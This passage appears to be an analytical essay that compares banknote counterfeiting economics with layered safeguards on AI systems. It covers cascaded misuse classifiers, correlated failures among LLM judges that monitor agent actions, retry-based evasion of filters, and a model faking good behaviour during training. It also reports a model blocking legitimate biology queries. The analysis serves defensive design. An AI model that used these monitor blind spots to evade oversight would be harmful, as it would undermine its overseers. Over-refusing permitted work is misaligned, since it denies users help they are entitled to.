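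Errors are unlikely to be independent. A virologist may spend all day asking innocent questions that resemble forbidden ones, and would soon collect three flags. Unless reviewers recognised such users quickly, the same few people would receive most of the false alarms.

### A cheap check before a costly one

Running a good classifier on every exchange may take a lot of computing power, so the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* works in two stages. First, a probe, a small program that uses very little computing power, screens every exchange by reading the model's internal computations. It passes about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a larger classifier, which makes the final decision. The whole system refuses only 0.05 per cent of queries, so the larger classifier refuses only about one in 110 of the exchanges it receives.

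This arrangement added 3.5 per cent to the cost of running the model. A single classifier that examined every exchange refused a slightly smaller share of queries, 0.038 per cent, but added 150 per cent to the cost. In *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic puts the extra cost of its new approach at about 1 per cent.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a variant with two thresholds. The probe alone classifies exchanges that score above both or below both, and only those in between go to a more expensive language model. The developer can control spending by adjusting the gap between the thresholds, since a wider gap sends more exchanges to the language model.

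The first stage needs a fairly low threshold for flagging exchanges, because the second stage cannot catch what the first misses. If the probe flags 98 per cent of forbidden exchanges and the classifier catches 95 per cent of those, the system catches 93 per cent overall. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable, because each one uses only a little computing time and the user need not notice it.

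The same principle would help in a shop. If a cashier checked every flagged note with a machine that rejected one genuine note in 1,000, only about 65 of the 65,000 wrongly flagged notes would remain, as long as the machine's mistakes were unrelated to the cashier's. If people miss rare things because they are rare, filtering should also help human reviewers, who will probably do better with a queue in which one case in 39 is real than with one in which 14 in a million are.

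### What false alarms cost honest users

When a shop refuses a genuine banknote, the customer is somewhat embarrassed and pays another way. A false alarm in an AI system can do more harm, and the harm falls mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. An average false alarm rate such as 0.05 per cent can hide this uneven burden, because most users never go near a forbidden subject.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false alarms but feared the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore blocked even requests that were very probably harmless. When the classifier flagged a query, a less capable model answered instead. This affected people who wanted to understand their symptoms or lab results, as well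 as doctors and students.

According to Anthropic, the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. In August 2026 it introduced a retrained version that reduced these switches by about 85 per cent in testing. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, and had checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests. In the terms of the banknote experiments, Anthropic was trying to improve the classifier's sensitivity, not just make it flag fewer requests. The announcement did not include detection rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic succeeded.

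Professional biologists gained much less from the change. The model still hands over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic advises against using it for biological research or drug development. False alarms also affected people trying to assess the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

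Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers also examine files, search results and anything else the model reads, so even careful users can set off an alarm with text they never typed. In some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for requests even when it blocks them before the model produces any output. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and the charge raises an evader's cost per attempt, much as a fee on email would for a spammer. But honest users also pay when the classifier is wrong, and Anthropic limits the charge to the categories with its lowest false-alarm rates. In others, such as cybersecurity, where it tells users to expect frequent switches, it doesn't charge for requests blocked at that stage.

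## How layers of defence combine and when they fail together

The detection rates in the last section are each for a single check, or layer, but an evader usually has to get past several. In 1993, the National Research Council argued that relying on one outstanding banknote feature would make a currency less secure, because counterfeiters could put all their effort into it. Its committee preferred a set of features that each required a different process to imitate, and wanted every new feature to make up for a weakness in the others. Engineers call this defence in depth. How much it helps depends on which evaders each layer stops and whether the layers miss the same things.

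### Five classes of counterfeiter

The National Research Council later divided counterfeiters into five classes by their tools and methods. Primitive counterfeiters alter genuine notes by hand, for instance by pasting new numbers onto a $10 note to make it a $100 note. Opportunists, typically about 18 years old, print a few notes at a time on home or office equipment and spend them in person or through friends. Petty criminals use similar equipment but may buy better paper and ink, and often carry on for years. Professional criminals have printing presses, trained staff and networks for distributing large quantities. State-sponsored counterfeiters can make their own paper and use the same printing methods as the US government.

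Secret Service figures for the 2005 fiscal year give a rough idea of how much each class produced:

| Class | Main tools | Passed | Seized | Share seized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Handwork on genuine notes | Very little | Very little | – |
| Opportunist and petty criminal | Home and office printers, copiers | $31.4m | $7.4m | 19% |
| Professional | Offset presses | $24.3m | $22.1m | 48% |
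| State-sponsored | Intaglio presses | $5.3m | $5.6m | 51% |

Police found about half of the professional and state-sponsored notes before anyone accepted them, but only a fifth of the notes from opportunists and petty criminals. The figures leave out counterfeits that the authorities never recovered. The difference still makes sense, because someone who prints three notes and spends them the same day has no stockpile to find.

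Security features deter small counterfeiting operations more than large ones. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) lists the main features that deter each class of counterfeiter and rates individual features. The table includes its ratings for the watermark and for a thread that glows under ultraviolet light.

| Class | Main deterrent features | Value of watermark | Value of fluorescent thread |
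|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Fine lines and microprinting, security strip | High | High |
| Opportunist | Paper and watermark, special inks and images, fine lines and microprinting, security strip | High | High |
| Petty criminal | Fine lines and microprinting, special inks and images | Good | Good |
| Professional | Machine-readable features | Low | Some |
| State-sponsored | Machine-readable features | Low | Low |

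The ratings are the committee's judgements, not measurements. In 2007 the National Research Council went further and concluded that the features then in use did not significantly deter professional or state-sponsored counterfeiters. It expected the police to deal with these groups, because large stockpiles and distribution networks are vulnerable to investigation. Security features and police work therefore each help against counterfeiters whom the other is less able to stop.

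Police work seems to have been effective abroad. Foreign seizures of counterfeit dollars fell from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005, which the National Research Council attributed to the closure of large operations, particularly in Colombia, and to diplomacy in Bulgaria. Falling seizures could also mean that police were finding a smaller share of the counterfeits, but the reported value of notes passed abroad stayed below about $5 million a year. The Council warned that nobody measures this value reliably. It added that state-sponsored counterfeiters may not care much about profit, so stopping them also takes political pressure.

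An AI service probably faces a similar range of evaders. A refusal alone may deter someone who is acting on impulse. A well-organised group might get past every filter that examines single requests, yet still be detectable from the pattern of its accounts and payments.

### The flow of counterfeit notes

Layers can also act at different stages of a counterfeit's life, and the flow model introduced earlier shows how their effects combine. Criminals print ρ counterfeits each year, and police seize c of them. A share s of attempts to spend the rest succeeds, so s(ρ − c) counterfeits enter circulation.

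Notes leave circulation in two ways. The model assumes that a recipient who spots a counterfeit either reports it or keeps it, so if holders try to spend each note θ times a year, failed attempts remove notes at a rate of (1 − s)θ. Banks remove them at a further rate of β. The amount in circulation, y, settles where these removals equal the inflow:

y = s(ρ − c) / [(1 − s)θ + β]

The National Research Council compared four kinds of feature, assuming as before that someone tries to spend each note about once a week and that a bank removes it after roughly a month. Production is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a feature is as easy as possible to imitate.

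| Feature | Production, ρ | Share of attempts that succeed, s | Amount in circulation | Average time in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to copy, easy to spot | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 7 days |
| Medium on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 10 days |
| Hard to copy, hard to spot | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 24 days |
| Hard to copy, easy to spot | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 7 days |

The published amounts are about ten times what the equation gives with these inputs, but only the ratios between the amounts matter. The times in the last column follow from the removal rate.

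A feature that is easy to copy but whose copies are easy to spot lets in as much counterfeit money as one that is hard to copy but whose copies are hard to spot, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The amounts in circulation differ only because people catch the first kind of note sooner. The medium feature does worst, letting in nearly three times as much (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). The committee concluded that, at least in this example, a feature that is strong in one respect is better than one that is adequate in both. A feature that is strong in both is better still, and leaves about a tenth as much counterfeit money in circulation as the best of the other three.

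All of these inputs are hypothetical, and the committee recommended large experiments under realistic conditions to replace them with measurements. The results are also sensitive to them. If holders tried to spend each note only five times a year, the hard-to-spot feature would leave 1.4 times as much in circulation as the easy-to-spot one, instead of 3.7 times. The medium feature would still come last.

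Deterring counterfeiters matters as well as reducing the number of fakes in circulation. Counterfeiters profit when someone first accepts a note, so if equal numbers of easy-to-spot and hard-to-spot fakes enter circulation, they earn the same from each kind. But they have to print nine times as many of the easy-to-spot notes to do so. Many would presumably give up. The model leaves this out because it sets production and passing separately, so it may underrate features that help the public catch fakes.

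### When a check hands the note back

In the model, a note that fails a check is removed, but many real machines return it. Industry representatives told the National Research Council that even basic note-counting machines caught 90 per cent of domestic counterfeits in controlled tests. But if a ticket machine rejects a note, the holder can try a cashier instead. The committee therefore expected machines outside the banking system to have little effect on how quickly counterfeits leave circulation.

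Suppose a check rejects a share d of counterfeits and removes a share k of those it rejects. If the holder keeps trying until the note is either accepted or gone, the chance that it eventually gets through is

(1 − d) / (1 − d + dk)

At a rejection rate of 90 per cent, a machine that keeps every rejected note lets 10 per cent of counterfeits through. If it keeps only one rejected note in ten, 53 per cent get through. If it keeps none, all of them get through, after an average of ten attempts each.

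Shops have good reason to hand back notes that their machines reject, because some of those notes are genuine and keeping them would mean confiscating customers' money. Machines in banks have a near-perfect record of identifying counterfeits, so banks can remove notes with much less risk of taking genuine ones.

A filter on an AI system has the same weakness if it blocks a request and lets the user try again without penalty. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, a patient evader will eventually get through. Banning the account after one block would be equivalent to keeping the note, but the developer would also ban honest users whenever the filter was wrong. A compromise is to ban an account at its third block. The evader would then have a 27 per cent chance of getting at least one request through before the ban, compared with 10 per cent with a ban at the first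 block. The charge for blocked requests described earlier is a milder measure, since the user can carry on.

### The arithmetic of independence

When an evader must get past several layers in a single attempt, the usual calculation is to multiply their miss rates. Three layers that each miss 20 per cent of attempts would jointly miss

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8 per cent. This is correct only if the layers fail independently, so that getting past one makes it no more likely that an evader gets past the next.

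Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of combining safety techniques depends on whether they fail independently. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the combined failure rate is one in ten, the same as for a single technique.

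Most real systems are somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a common-cause failure, in which all three layers fail for the same reason, and that otherwise each misses 20 per cent independently. The joint miss rate is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058

or 5.8 per cent, about seven times the original estimate. A fourth layer of the same kind would reduce it only to 5.2 per cent. Halving the chance of a common-cause failure would reduce it to 3.3 per cent.

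Testing the layers separately would not reveal the problem. Each would show a miss rate of 24 per cent, and multiplying the three rates would give a reassuring combined miss rate of 1.4 per cent.

A common-cause failure also matters more to an evader than its share of attempts suggests. If one method in twenty gets past all three layers every time, an evader who finds it can keep using it, even though the average detection rate is about 94 per cent.

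### How often AI layers fail together

The closest evidence on AI oversight comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The others were language models acting as judges. The checks should have blocked 560 of the 1,119 actions.

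| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The number of actions that both the rules and the judge missed was almost exactly what would be expected if their misses were independent. For the two judges, it was nearly five times the expected number. By Yang's stricter measure, any two of the judges were equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rules plus one judge were equivalent to about two.

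Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for such results. If two layers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their misses, they jointly miss

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the value expected under independence, and the second is the amount added by correlation. For the two judges in the table, r is about 0.43.

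Larger panels of models have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. Kohli then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items, although independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Kohli estimates that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges, and that panels of people were roughly twice as independent.

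Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in one test failed on the same 5.2 per cent of mathematics problems, more than twice the share that the pairwise correlations implied. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those problems right. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 per cent. Answering mathematics problems also differs a lot from monitoring an agent, but a common-cause failure rate of 5 per cent is evidently not far-fetched.

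### What the failures have in common

Shared training is one likely cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

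The problem may be worst when a single family of models does every job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI writes, defends and tests. If all three stages rely on related models, one model may introduce a flaw that the second misses and the third never tests for. Training methods can also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three methods that are easy to add to current systems were vulnerable to the same five conditions, one of which was a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Their analysis is theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory.

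Unrelated models can still fail together, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose one forbidden action in ten is hard to recognise, and two judges each miss 70 per cent of the hard actions and 4 per cent of the easy ones. Even if their errors are otherwise unrelated, each misses about 10.6 per cent overall and they jointly miss 5 per cent, much as in Yang's experiment. Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32 and 62 per cent of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how he measured it, and could not establish what caused the rest.

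Layers also fail together when they all rely on the same incomplete information. In one of Yang's tests, a judge that was given only the proposed actions missed five of 87 dangerous ones. It missed none when it was also given descriptions written by people. This comparison overstates the value of the descriptions, since they often named the threat. But if the text of an action doesn't reveal what makes it dangerous, a second monitor reading the same text will probably not help much, while one with access to the account's history or the action's effects might.

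### Choosing layers that fail differently

There is only weak evidence that buying a second monitor from another company helps. When Yang added a judge from a third company, its misses correlated with the other judges' misses about as strongly as theirs did with one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 among leading models from three companies, which made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

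Gorbett and colleagues found a small benefit from mixing model families. In one comparison, using models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the models, that share rose slightly. Shared errors depend on each model's accuracy as well as on the correlation, and a more independent monitor may be less accurate. Reading models' internal computations instead of their written answers also reduced shared errors, from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent, but only because this method was more accurate, and the remaining errors were no more independent.

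Layers seem to help more when they differ more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones. On one test, adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the panel's independent information and made its majority vote slightly more accurate. But three of the leading models did better on their own, scoring 93.3 per cent against the mixed panel's 91.5 per cent. On a second test, the mixed panel had the most accurate vote.

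Yang's fixed rules were different enough from the judges to fail almost independently of them, but they worked well only on familiar kinds of action. They missed 53 per cent of a set of actions they were not designed for. In a test on another team's data, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway to independence. No one in these experiments studied the layers and adapted to them, as a determined evader would.

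The way a system combines its layers also affects how much it catches and how often it raises false alarms. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. A system that blocks an action whenever any monitor objects can stop an evasion attempt that only one monitor detects, which a majority vote would let through. But it also raises more false alarms. Three layers that each wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of legitimate actions would together flag about 1.5 per cent if their false alarms were unrelated.

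Yang recommends testing the whole set of layers together. An extra package of rules reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but it caught nothing that had got past both the original rules and any panel of three judges. One judge's miss rate was 1.4 per cent if referring an action to a human reviewer counted as a catch, and 9.8 per cent if it did not. Which figure applies in practice depends on whether there is a reviewer with time to look.

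## How counterfeiters respond to better checking

The detection rates in the last two sections all come from tests in which the evaders did not adapt. Outside such tests, counterfeiters can respond to better checking by making better notes or by giving up. The people who accept notes may also start checking more carefully or stop checking. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) models how both sides adapt and compares the model with US records of about 14 million counterfeit notes.

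### How the model works

Counterfeiters decide whether to enter the business and, if they do, choose the quality of their notes, q. A better copy costs more to make but is harder to spot. Recipients can't tell a counterfeiter from an honest customer, so they choose how much effort to put into checking every note. The detection rate, v, rises with effort and falls with quality. If counterfeiters double the quality of their notes, recipients need twice the effort to keep it the same.

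A counterfeiter's profit is

f(v)xΔ − c(q) − ℓ

where x is the number of notes produced, Δ is the value of each note, and f(v) is the share that gets into circulation. The cost of making notes of quality q is c(q), and ℓ is the expected loss from punishment. Quercioli and Smith treat ℓ as a fixed cost of doing business, since they assume that the police catch every counterfeiter eventually.

Anyone can become a counterfeiter. If counterfeiting is profitable, more people enter, fakes become more common and recipients check more carefully, until the profit is gone. If it loses money, counterfeiters leave and recipients check less carefully. Profit therefore settles at zero. Zero profit, together with the counterfeiters' choice of the most profitable quality, determines both q and v.

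The share of notes that are fake depends on the recipients. A recipient loses money only if the note is fake, they miss it, and the next person to handle it catches it. (A fake that nobody ever notices is as good as a real note.) Few people will search carefully for something they almost never meet, so there must be enough fakes around to make the necessary effort worthwhile. The share of fakes, κ, settles at

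κ = cost of a slightly higher detection rate / (δΔ)

where δ is the chance that someone discovers a fake the next time it changes hands. If fakes became rarer than this, people would check less and counterfeiting would pay again.

### A worked example

Quercioli and Smith illustrate the model with simple formulas. Producing notes of quality q costs q⁵, and detecting a share v of fakes takes effort qv³, so catching 80 per cent of fakes takes eight times as much effort as catching 40 per cent. Each counterfeiter makes two notes and expects to lose 10 through punishment. No police seize notes on the way, so f(v) is 1 − v. One transaction in four is with a bank, and banks catch 80 per cent of fakes. The units are arbitrary, and the resulting shares of fakes are far higher than the real share, which is about one US note in 10,000 according to the paper.

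Nobody fakes notes worth 5 or less, because even if both notes got through, they would only pay for the punishment. For more valuable notes, the detection rate works out at

v = (15/16) × (1 − 5/Δ)

which is about 0.70 for a note worth 20. The counterfeiter then gets 30 per cent of the notes into circulation and takes in 2 × 20 × 0.30, or about 11.9 before rounding. Punishment uses up 10 of this and production the other 1.9, which buys a quality of about 1.13.

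The chance of discovery at the next transaction is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.70, or about 0.73. The cost of a slightly higher detection rate is 3qv², or about 1.68. Dividing this cost by 0.73 × 20 gives a share of fakes of about 0.12.

| Value of note | Quality of fakes | Checking effort | Detection rate | Share of notes that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | – | 0 | – | 0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 47% | 10.9% |
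| 20 | 1.13 | 0.39 | 70% | 11.6% |
| 50 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 84% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 1.64 | 1.16 | 89% | 4.5% |

Counterfeiters make better copies of more valuable notes, but recipients increase their checking effort by even more, so the detection rate rises with the note's value, though never above 15/16 (about 94 per cent). The share of fakes first rises with the note's value and then falls, because people who could lose 100 on a single note will check carefully even if fakes are fairly rare.

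The same formulas show what happens to a note worth 20 when something else changes.

| Change | Quality of fakes | Checking effort | Detection rate | Share of notes that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 0.39 | 70% | 11.6% |
| Punishment doubles | 1.05 | 0.11 | 47% | 6.2% |
| Punishment halves | 1.17 | 0.65 | 82% | 14.5% |
| Checking takes half the effort | 1.13 | 0.20 | 70% | 5.8% |
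| Copying costs half as much | 1.30 | 0.45 | 70% | 13.3% |

### Heavier punishment, lighter checking

Doubling the punishment roughly halves the share of fakes, but the public also checks less, so the detection rate falls from 70 to 47 per cent. If recipients kept checking as hard as before, every counterfeiter would lose money, so some leave the business. As fakes become rarer, recipients check less carefully, until the remaining counterfeiters pass enough notes to cover the heavier penalty.

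In an earlier abstract, *Counterfeit $$$*, Quercioli and Smith (2006) warned that law enforcement could have perverse effects by crowding out the public's checks. In their 2015 model, higher penalties still reduce the share of fakes. But when the model includes police who seize fake notes before they circulate, more policing makes the public check less and leads counterfeiters to make better notes.

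According to a simpler and more pessimistic theory, which Rauhut (2009) describes in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, heavier punishment leads to less inspection and has no effect on crime. Suppose an offence brings in 100 and an offender who meets an inspector loses 500. Offenders break even when inspectors check 20 per cent of the time, or 10 per cent if the loss doubles. Suppose also that an inspection costs the inspector 5 and catching an offender earns a reward of 50. Inspectors break even when 10 per cent of people offend, whatever the punishment. In equilibrium both sides must break even, so a heavier punishment changes only how often inspectors check. Rauhut (2015) sums up the theory in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, writing that each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

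The two models give different results because they treat the effort of checking differently. In Rauhut's model every inspection takes the same effort, so it always takes the same amount of crime to make inspecting worthwhile. In Quercioli and Smith's model the first bit of checking is easy and each further improvement is harder. When recipients can get by with a lower detection rate, they skip the hardest checking, and fewer fakes are enough to justify the rest. This seems closer to how people handle banknotes, since a glance takes almost no effort and a careful inspection holds up the queue.

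### Cheaper checking and cheaper copying

Making notes easier to check also reduces the share of fakes. Quercioli and Smith find that people generally then spend less effort checking but catch a larger share of fakes, and counterfeiters make cruder notes. In the example, the new feature halves the effort needed to reach any given detection rate, so the quality of fakes and the detection rate do not change. The only benefit is that there are half as many fakes, so someone who measured only the detection rate would conclude that the feature had achieved nothing.

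Cheaper copying has the opposite effect. Counterfeiters make better notes, recipients have to check more carefully, and fakes become more common. The detection rate also falls if the new technology makes it proportionately cheaper to improve a copy.

A rival model casts some doubt on the benefit of easier checking. In *Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange* (Fung and Shao, 2011), sellers decide whether to trade at all. If checking becomes more expensive, they stay in the market only if more of their customers have genuine money, so in equilibrium there is less counterfeiting when checking costs more. Making notes harder to copy can also backfire in this model. Fung and Shao conclude that a central bank does better to combine several measures than to rely on one.

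Quercioli and Smith leave out decisions about whether to trade, arguing that they hardly matter when only one note in 10,000 is fake. That is reasonable in normal times, because few shops would close over a risk that small, but people can overreact. Chant's *Counterfeiting* (2004) reports that Canadians found fewer than three counterfeit $100 notes for every 10,000 genuine ones in 2001, yet up to 15 per cent of merchants in some areas refused the note. I would give more weight to Quercioli and Smith's model for everyday checking, but it can't describe a scare like this one.

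### Which notes counterfeiters choose

The model's predictions about note values are the easiest to test, because the Secret Service records each counterfeit's denomination. From 1990 to 2007, the yearly number of passed counterfeits per million genuine notes averaged:

| $1 | $5 | $10 | $20 | $50 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 71 | 72 | 50 | 81 |

Counterfeiters rarely counterfeit the $1 note, as the model predicts. The predicted fall in the counterfeiting rate at high values doesn't appear in the US figures, perhaps because the largest US note is only $100. It does appear in Europe, where the rate for the €500 note was less than a tenth of the rate for the €200 note. However, large notes probably change hands less often, which gives counterfeiters fewer chances to pass them and would lower the yearly rate even if people checked no more carefully. Quercioli and Smith adjust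 for this in the United States and find that the $100 note is clearly the most counterfeited per transaction.

The quality of counterfeits also rises with the value of the note. Between 1995 and 2004, counterfeiters used cheap digital methods for an average of 81 per cent of the counterfeit $5 notes passed, but only 43 per cent of the $100 notes. This pattern has continued. *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025) reports that nearly 90 per cent of the counterfeits of $20 and below were of low quality. Of the $102 million in counterfeits passed in the United States in the 2023 fiscal year, $76 million was in $100 notes and less than $2 million was in high-quality copies of $20 and smaller notes.

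The third prediction is about the counterfeiter's risk: the share of notes that gets through should fall as their value rises, but less than proportionally. If profit is zero, that share must equal the average cost of a note divided by its value. If quality stayed the same, a fake $10 note would need to get through only half as often as a fake $5 note, but counterfeiters make better copies of more valuable notes, and those cost more. Quercioli and Smith's figures fit the prediction. They imply that about 67 per cent of counterfeit $5 notes were passed and the rest seized, compared with 36 per cent of $100 notes, so the share fell by less than half while the value rose twentyfold.

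The same figures imply that the average cost of a counterfeit is at most $3.37 for a $5 note and $35.70 for a $100 note. These amounts are also upper limits on the price one criminal could charge another. A deputy governor of the Bank of Canada told Quercioli and Smith that these limits were realistic.

Seizures are an indirect measure of how carefully people check, though. Professional counterfeiters make many of the fake $100 notes, and police can raid their stockpiles, so the share seized could rise with a note's value even if recipients checked all notes equally carefully.

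Better evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, which examines notes after shops and commercial banks have had a chance to reject them. In the three years for which Quercioli and Smith have data, the share of passed counterfeits that reached the Federal Reserve was highest for the $1 note and fell steadily up to the $50 note. Since fakes of small notes are usually crude, the likely reason is that hardly anyone looks at a $1 note. The share rose again for the $100 note, possibly because the best copies also fool commercial banks.

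People put little effort into checking banknotes, including valuable ones. Quercioli and Smith estimate from the rate at which people discover counterfeits that a little more checking is worth at most about a quarter of a cent per transaction, even for a $100 note.

### Why large batches are hard to pass

The model assumes a fixed number of notes per counterfeiter, so it can't explain why someone with a good printing press doesn't print millions. Judson's explanation is that distribution gets harder as the volume grows. A shop might accept a batch of counterfeits once, but it will be wary of the same customer afterwards. As victims and local police learn about the notes, they warn others and look more closely, so the counterfeiter has to spread the notes over a wider area. The notes are also bulky, since $1 million in $100 notes weighs about 20 pounds and fills a briefcase. Anyone carrying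 more than $10,000 across the US border must also declare it.

The Department of Justice Canada's *A Typology of Profit-Driven Crimes* explains that before digital printing, counterfeiters had to print long runs to recover the cost of their equipment. But large batches required more sophisticated ways of passing the notes, often over long distances.

Rising costs limit a counterfeiting campaign. Suppose each note brings in $40 after production costs, and each costs one cent more to pass than the one before. The counterfeiter does best to stop at about 4,000 notes, when passing another would cost the full $40. The profit is then about $80,000 before set-up costs. If the cost of passing rises by two cents per note instead, the best number falls to 2,000 and the profit to $40,000. Anyone whose set-up costs exceed $40,000 will then stay out.

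Unlike counterfeit banknotes, an AI evasion method does not have to be physically transported, so using it more may not become harder or riskier unless the developer makes it so. The developer could look for links between accounts, so that each extra use increases the chance of exposing the whole campaign. Limiting how much each new account can do would also help, because a larger campaign would then need more accounts, which get harder to obtain without attracting notice.

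### None or a lot

*A model of money counterfeits* (Lengwiler, 1997) describes a central bank that chooses the note design that minimises the cost of printing plus the public's expected losses, and a counterfeiter who then decides how to respond. Depending on the note's value, the model predicts either no counterfeiting or a lot of it.

If every extra fake costs the same and earns the same, a counterfeiter who can profit from one note can profit from a million, and one who loses money on the first has no reason to print a second. Counterfeiting can stay at a moderate level only if it becomes less attractive as it grows. In Quercioli and Smith's model, this happens because recipients check notes more carefully, and in Judson's account, because passing fakes becomes more expensive.

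A literature review from the Bank of Canada (2011) explains that security features cost little compared with what people could lose on a valuable note, so the central bank makes valuable notes too expensive to fake. It spends less on protecting small notes, and counterfeiters copy them in large numbers. The review finds mixed support for this. Canada's $10 note was the most counterfeited in the early 2000s, when it was less secure than the others. But from 2008 the $100 note had the highest counterfeiting rate, although all the notes in that series had the same security features. The US $1 note has few security features, yet hardly anyone fakes it. Counterfeiters evidently want a note that is both worth copying and easy enough to copy, and Lengwiler's account gives too little weight to whether a note is worth copying.

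In the model in *A Model of (the Threat of) Counterfeiting*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, fakes never circulate alongside real money. If they are expensive enough to make, nobody makes any, and if they are too cheap, people stop using money. In *Will The New $100 Bill Decrease Counterfeiting?*, Green and Weber (1996) modeled a government that issues a more secure note but keeps accepting the old one. In their model, counterfeiting of the old note might continue, stop at once or fade away. It can continue only if the authorities are not too likely to confiscate the fakes, so vigorous confiscation can end it, and a new note may reduce the amount of confiscation needed.

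Judson takes the theoretical work to mean that only very low or very high levels of counterfeiting can last. If so, a security improvement that leaves counterfeiting slightly profitable might achieve little, while a small further improvement might nearly eliminate it. The Canadian figures suggest that real changes are less clear-cut, but a defender who sees no benefit from a first improvement still shouldn't assume that the next will fail.

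### What adaptation does to a detection rate

People look harder at a $100 note than at a $5 note because they would lose more by accepting a fake. An AI developer has a weaker incentive, since most of the harm from a missed evasion falls on other people, so it may monitor all requests equally closely. In the worked example, if recipients put the same effort of 0.39 into every note, they would catch 76 per cent of fake notes worth 10, but only 62 per cent of the better fakes that counterfeiters make of notes worth 100. A developer that monitored all requests equally would likewise tend to miss a larger share of the attempts in which evaders have the most to gain. To reverse this, it has to direct more effort to the most dangerous requests.

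A check's detection rate also depends on who was trying to evade it when the rate was measured. Once a developer installs a check, the crudest attempts are no longer worthwhile, and the remaining evaders have a reason to make better ones, so the detection rate will probably fall. Developers can partly anticipate this by repeating their tests with new attempts and by giving testers a budget that reflects what a real evader would gain from success.

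A high detection rate also does not mean there is little evasion. In the example, halving the punishment raises the detection rate to 82 per cent but makes fakes more common, while doubling it lowers the detection rate and makes fakes rarer. Central banks can count counterfeits directly because notes eventually come back to them. An AI developer could get a similar count by examining a random sample of past traffic much more thoroughly than its everyday monitors do. Like the Federal Reserve's figures, the results would show which kinds of evasion the earlier checks missed.

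The crowding-out result matters most for staff and budgets, since rare misuse doesn't make a classifier less thorough. If account bans and legal threats reduce misuse, the developer may be tempted to employ fewer reviewers. In the model, the lighter checking does little damage because every counterfeiter faces the same penalty. But someone who uses disposable accounts from a country where the developer cannot sue has much less to fear from bans and lawsuits, and would still benefit from the lighter checking.

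## What happened when banknotes and printers changed

The model in the last section predicts that counterfeiting will fall when notes become harder to copy or easier to check, and rise when copying becomes cheaper. Canada and the United States have seen both kinds of change since the 1960s, and their records show roughly how counterfeiting changed afterward.

### Canada's coloured notes

Since it opened in 1935, the Bank of Canada has issued a new series of notes about every 15 years. *The Canadian Journey* (Moxley, Meubus and Brown, 2007), a history by the Bank's staff, explains that counterfeiters make better copies as they become familiar with a design. Heavy counterfeiting of the 1954 series began only after 13 years. By 1973 there were more than 950 counterfeits for every million genuine $50 notes, and shops remained reluctant to accept the $50 for many years afterwards.

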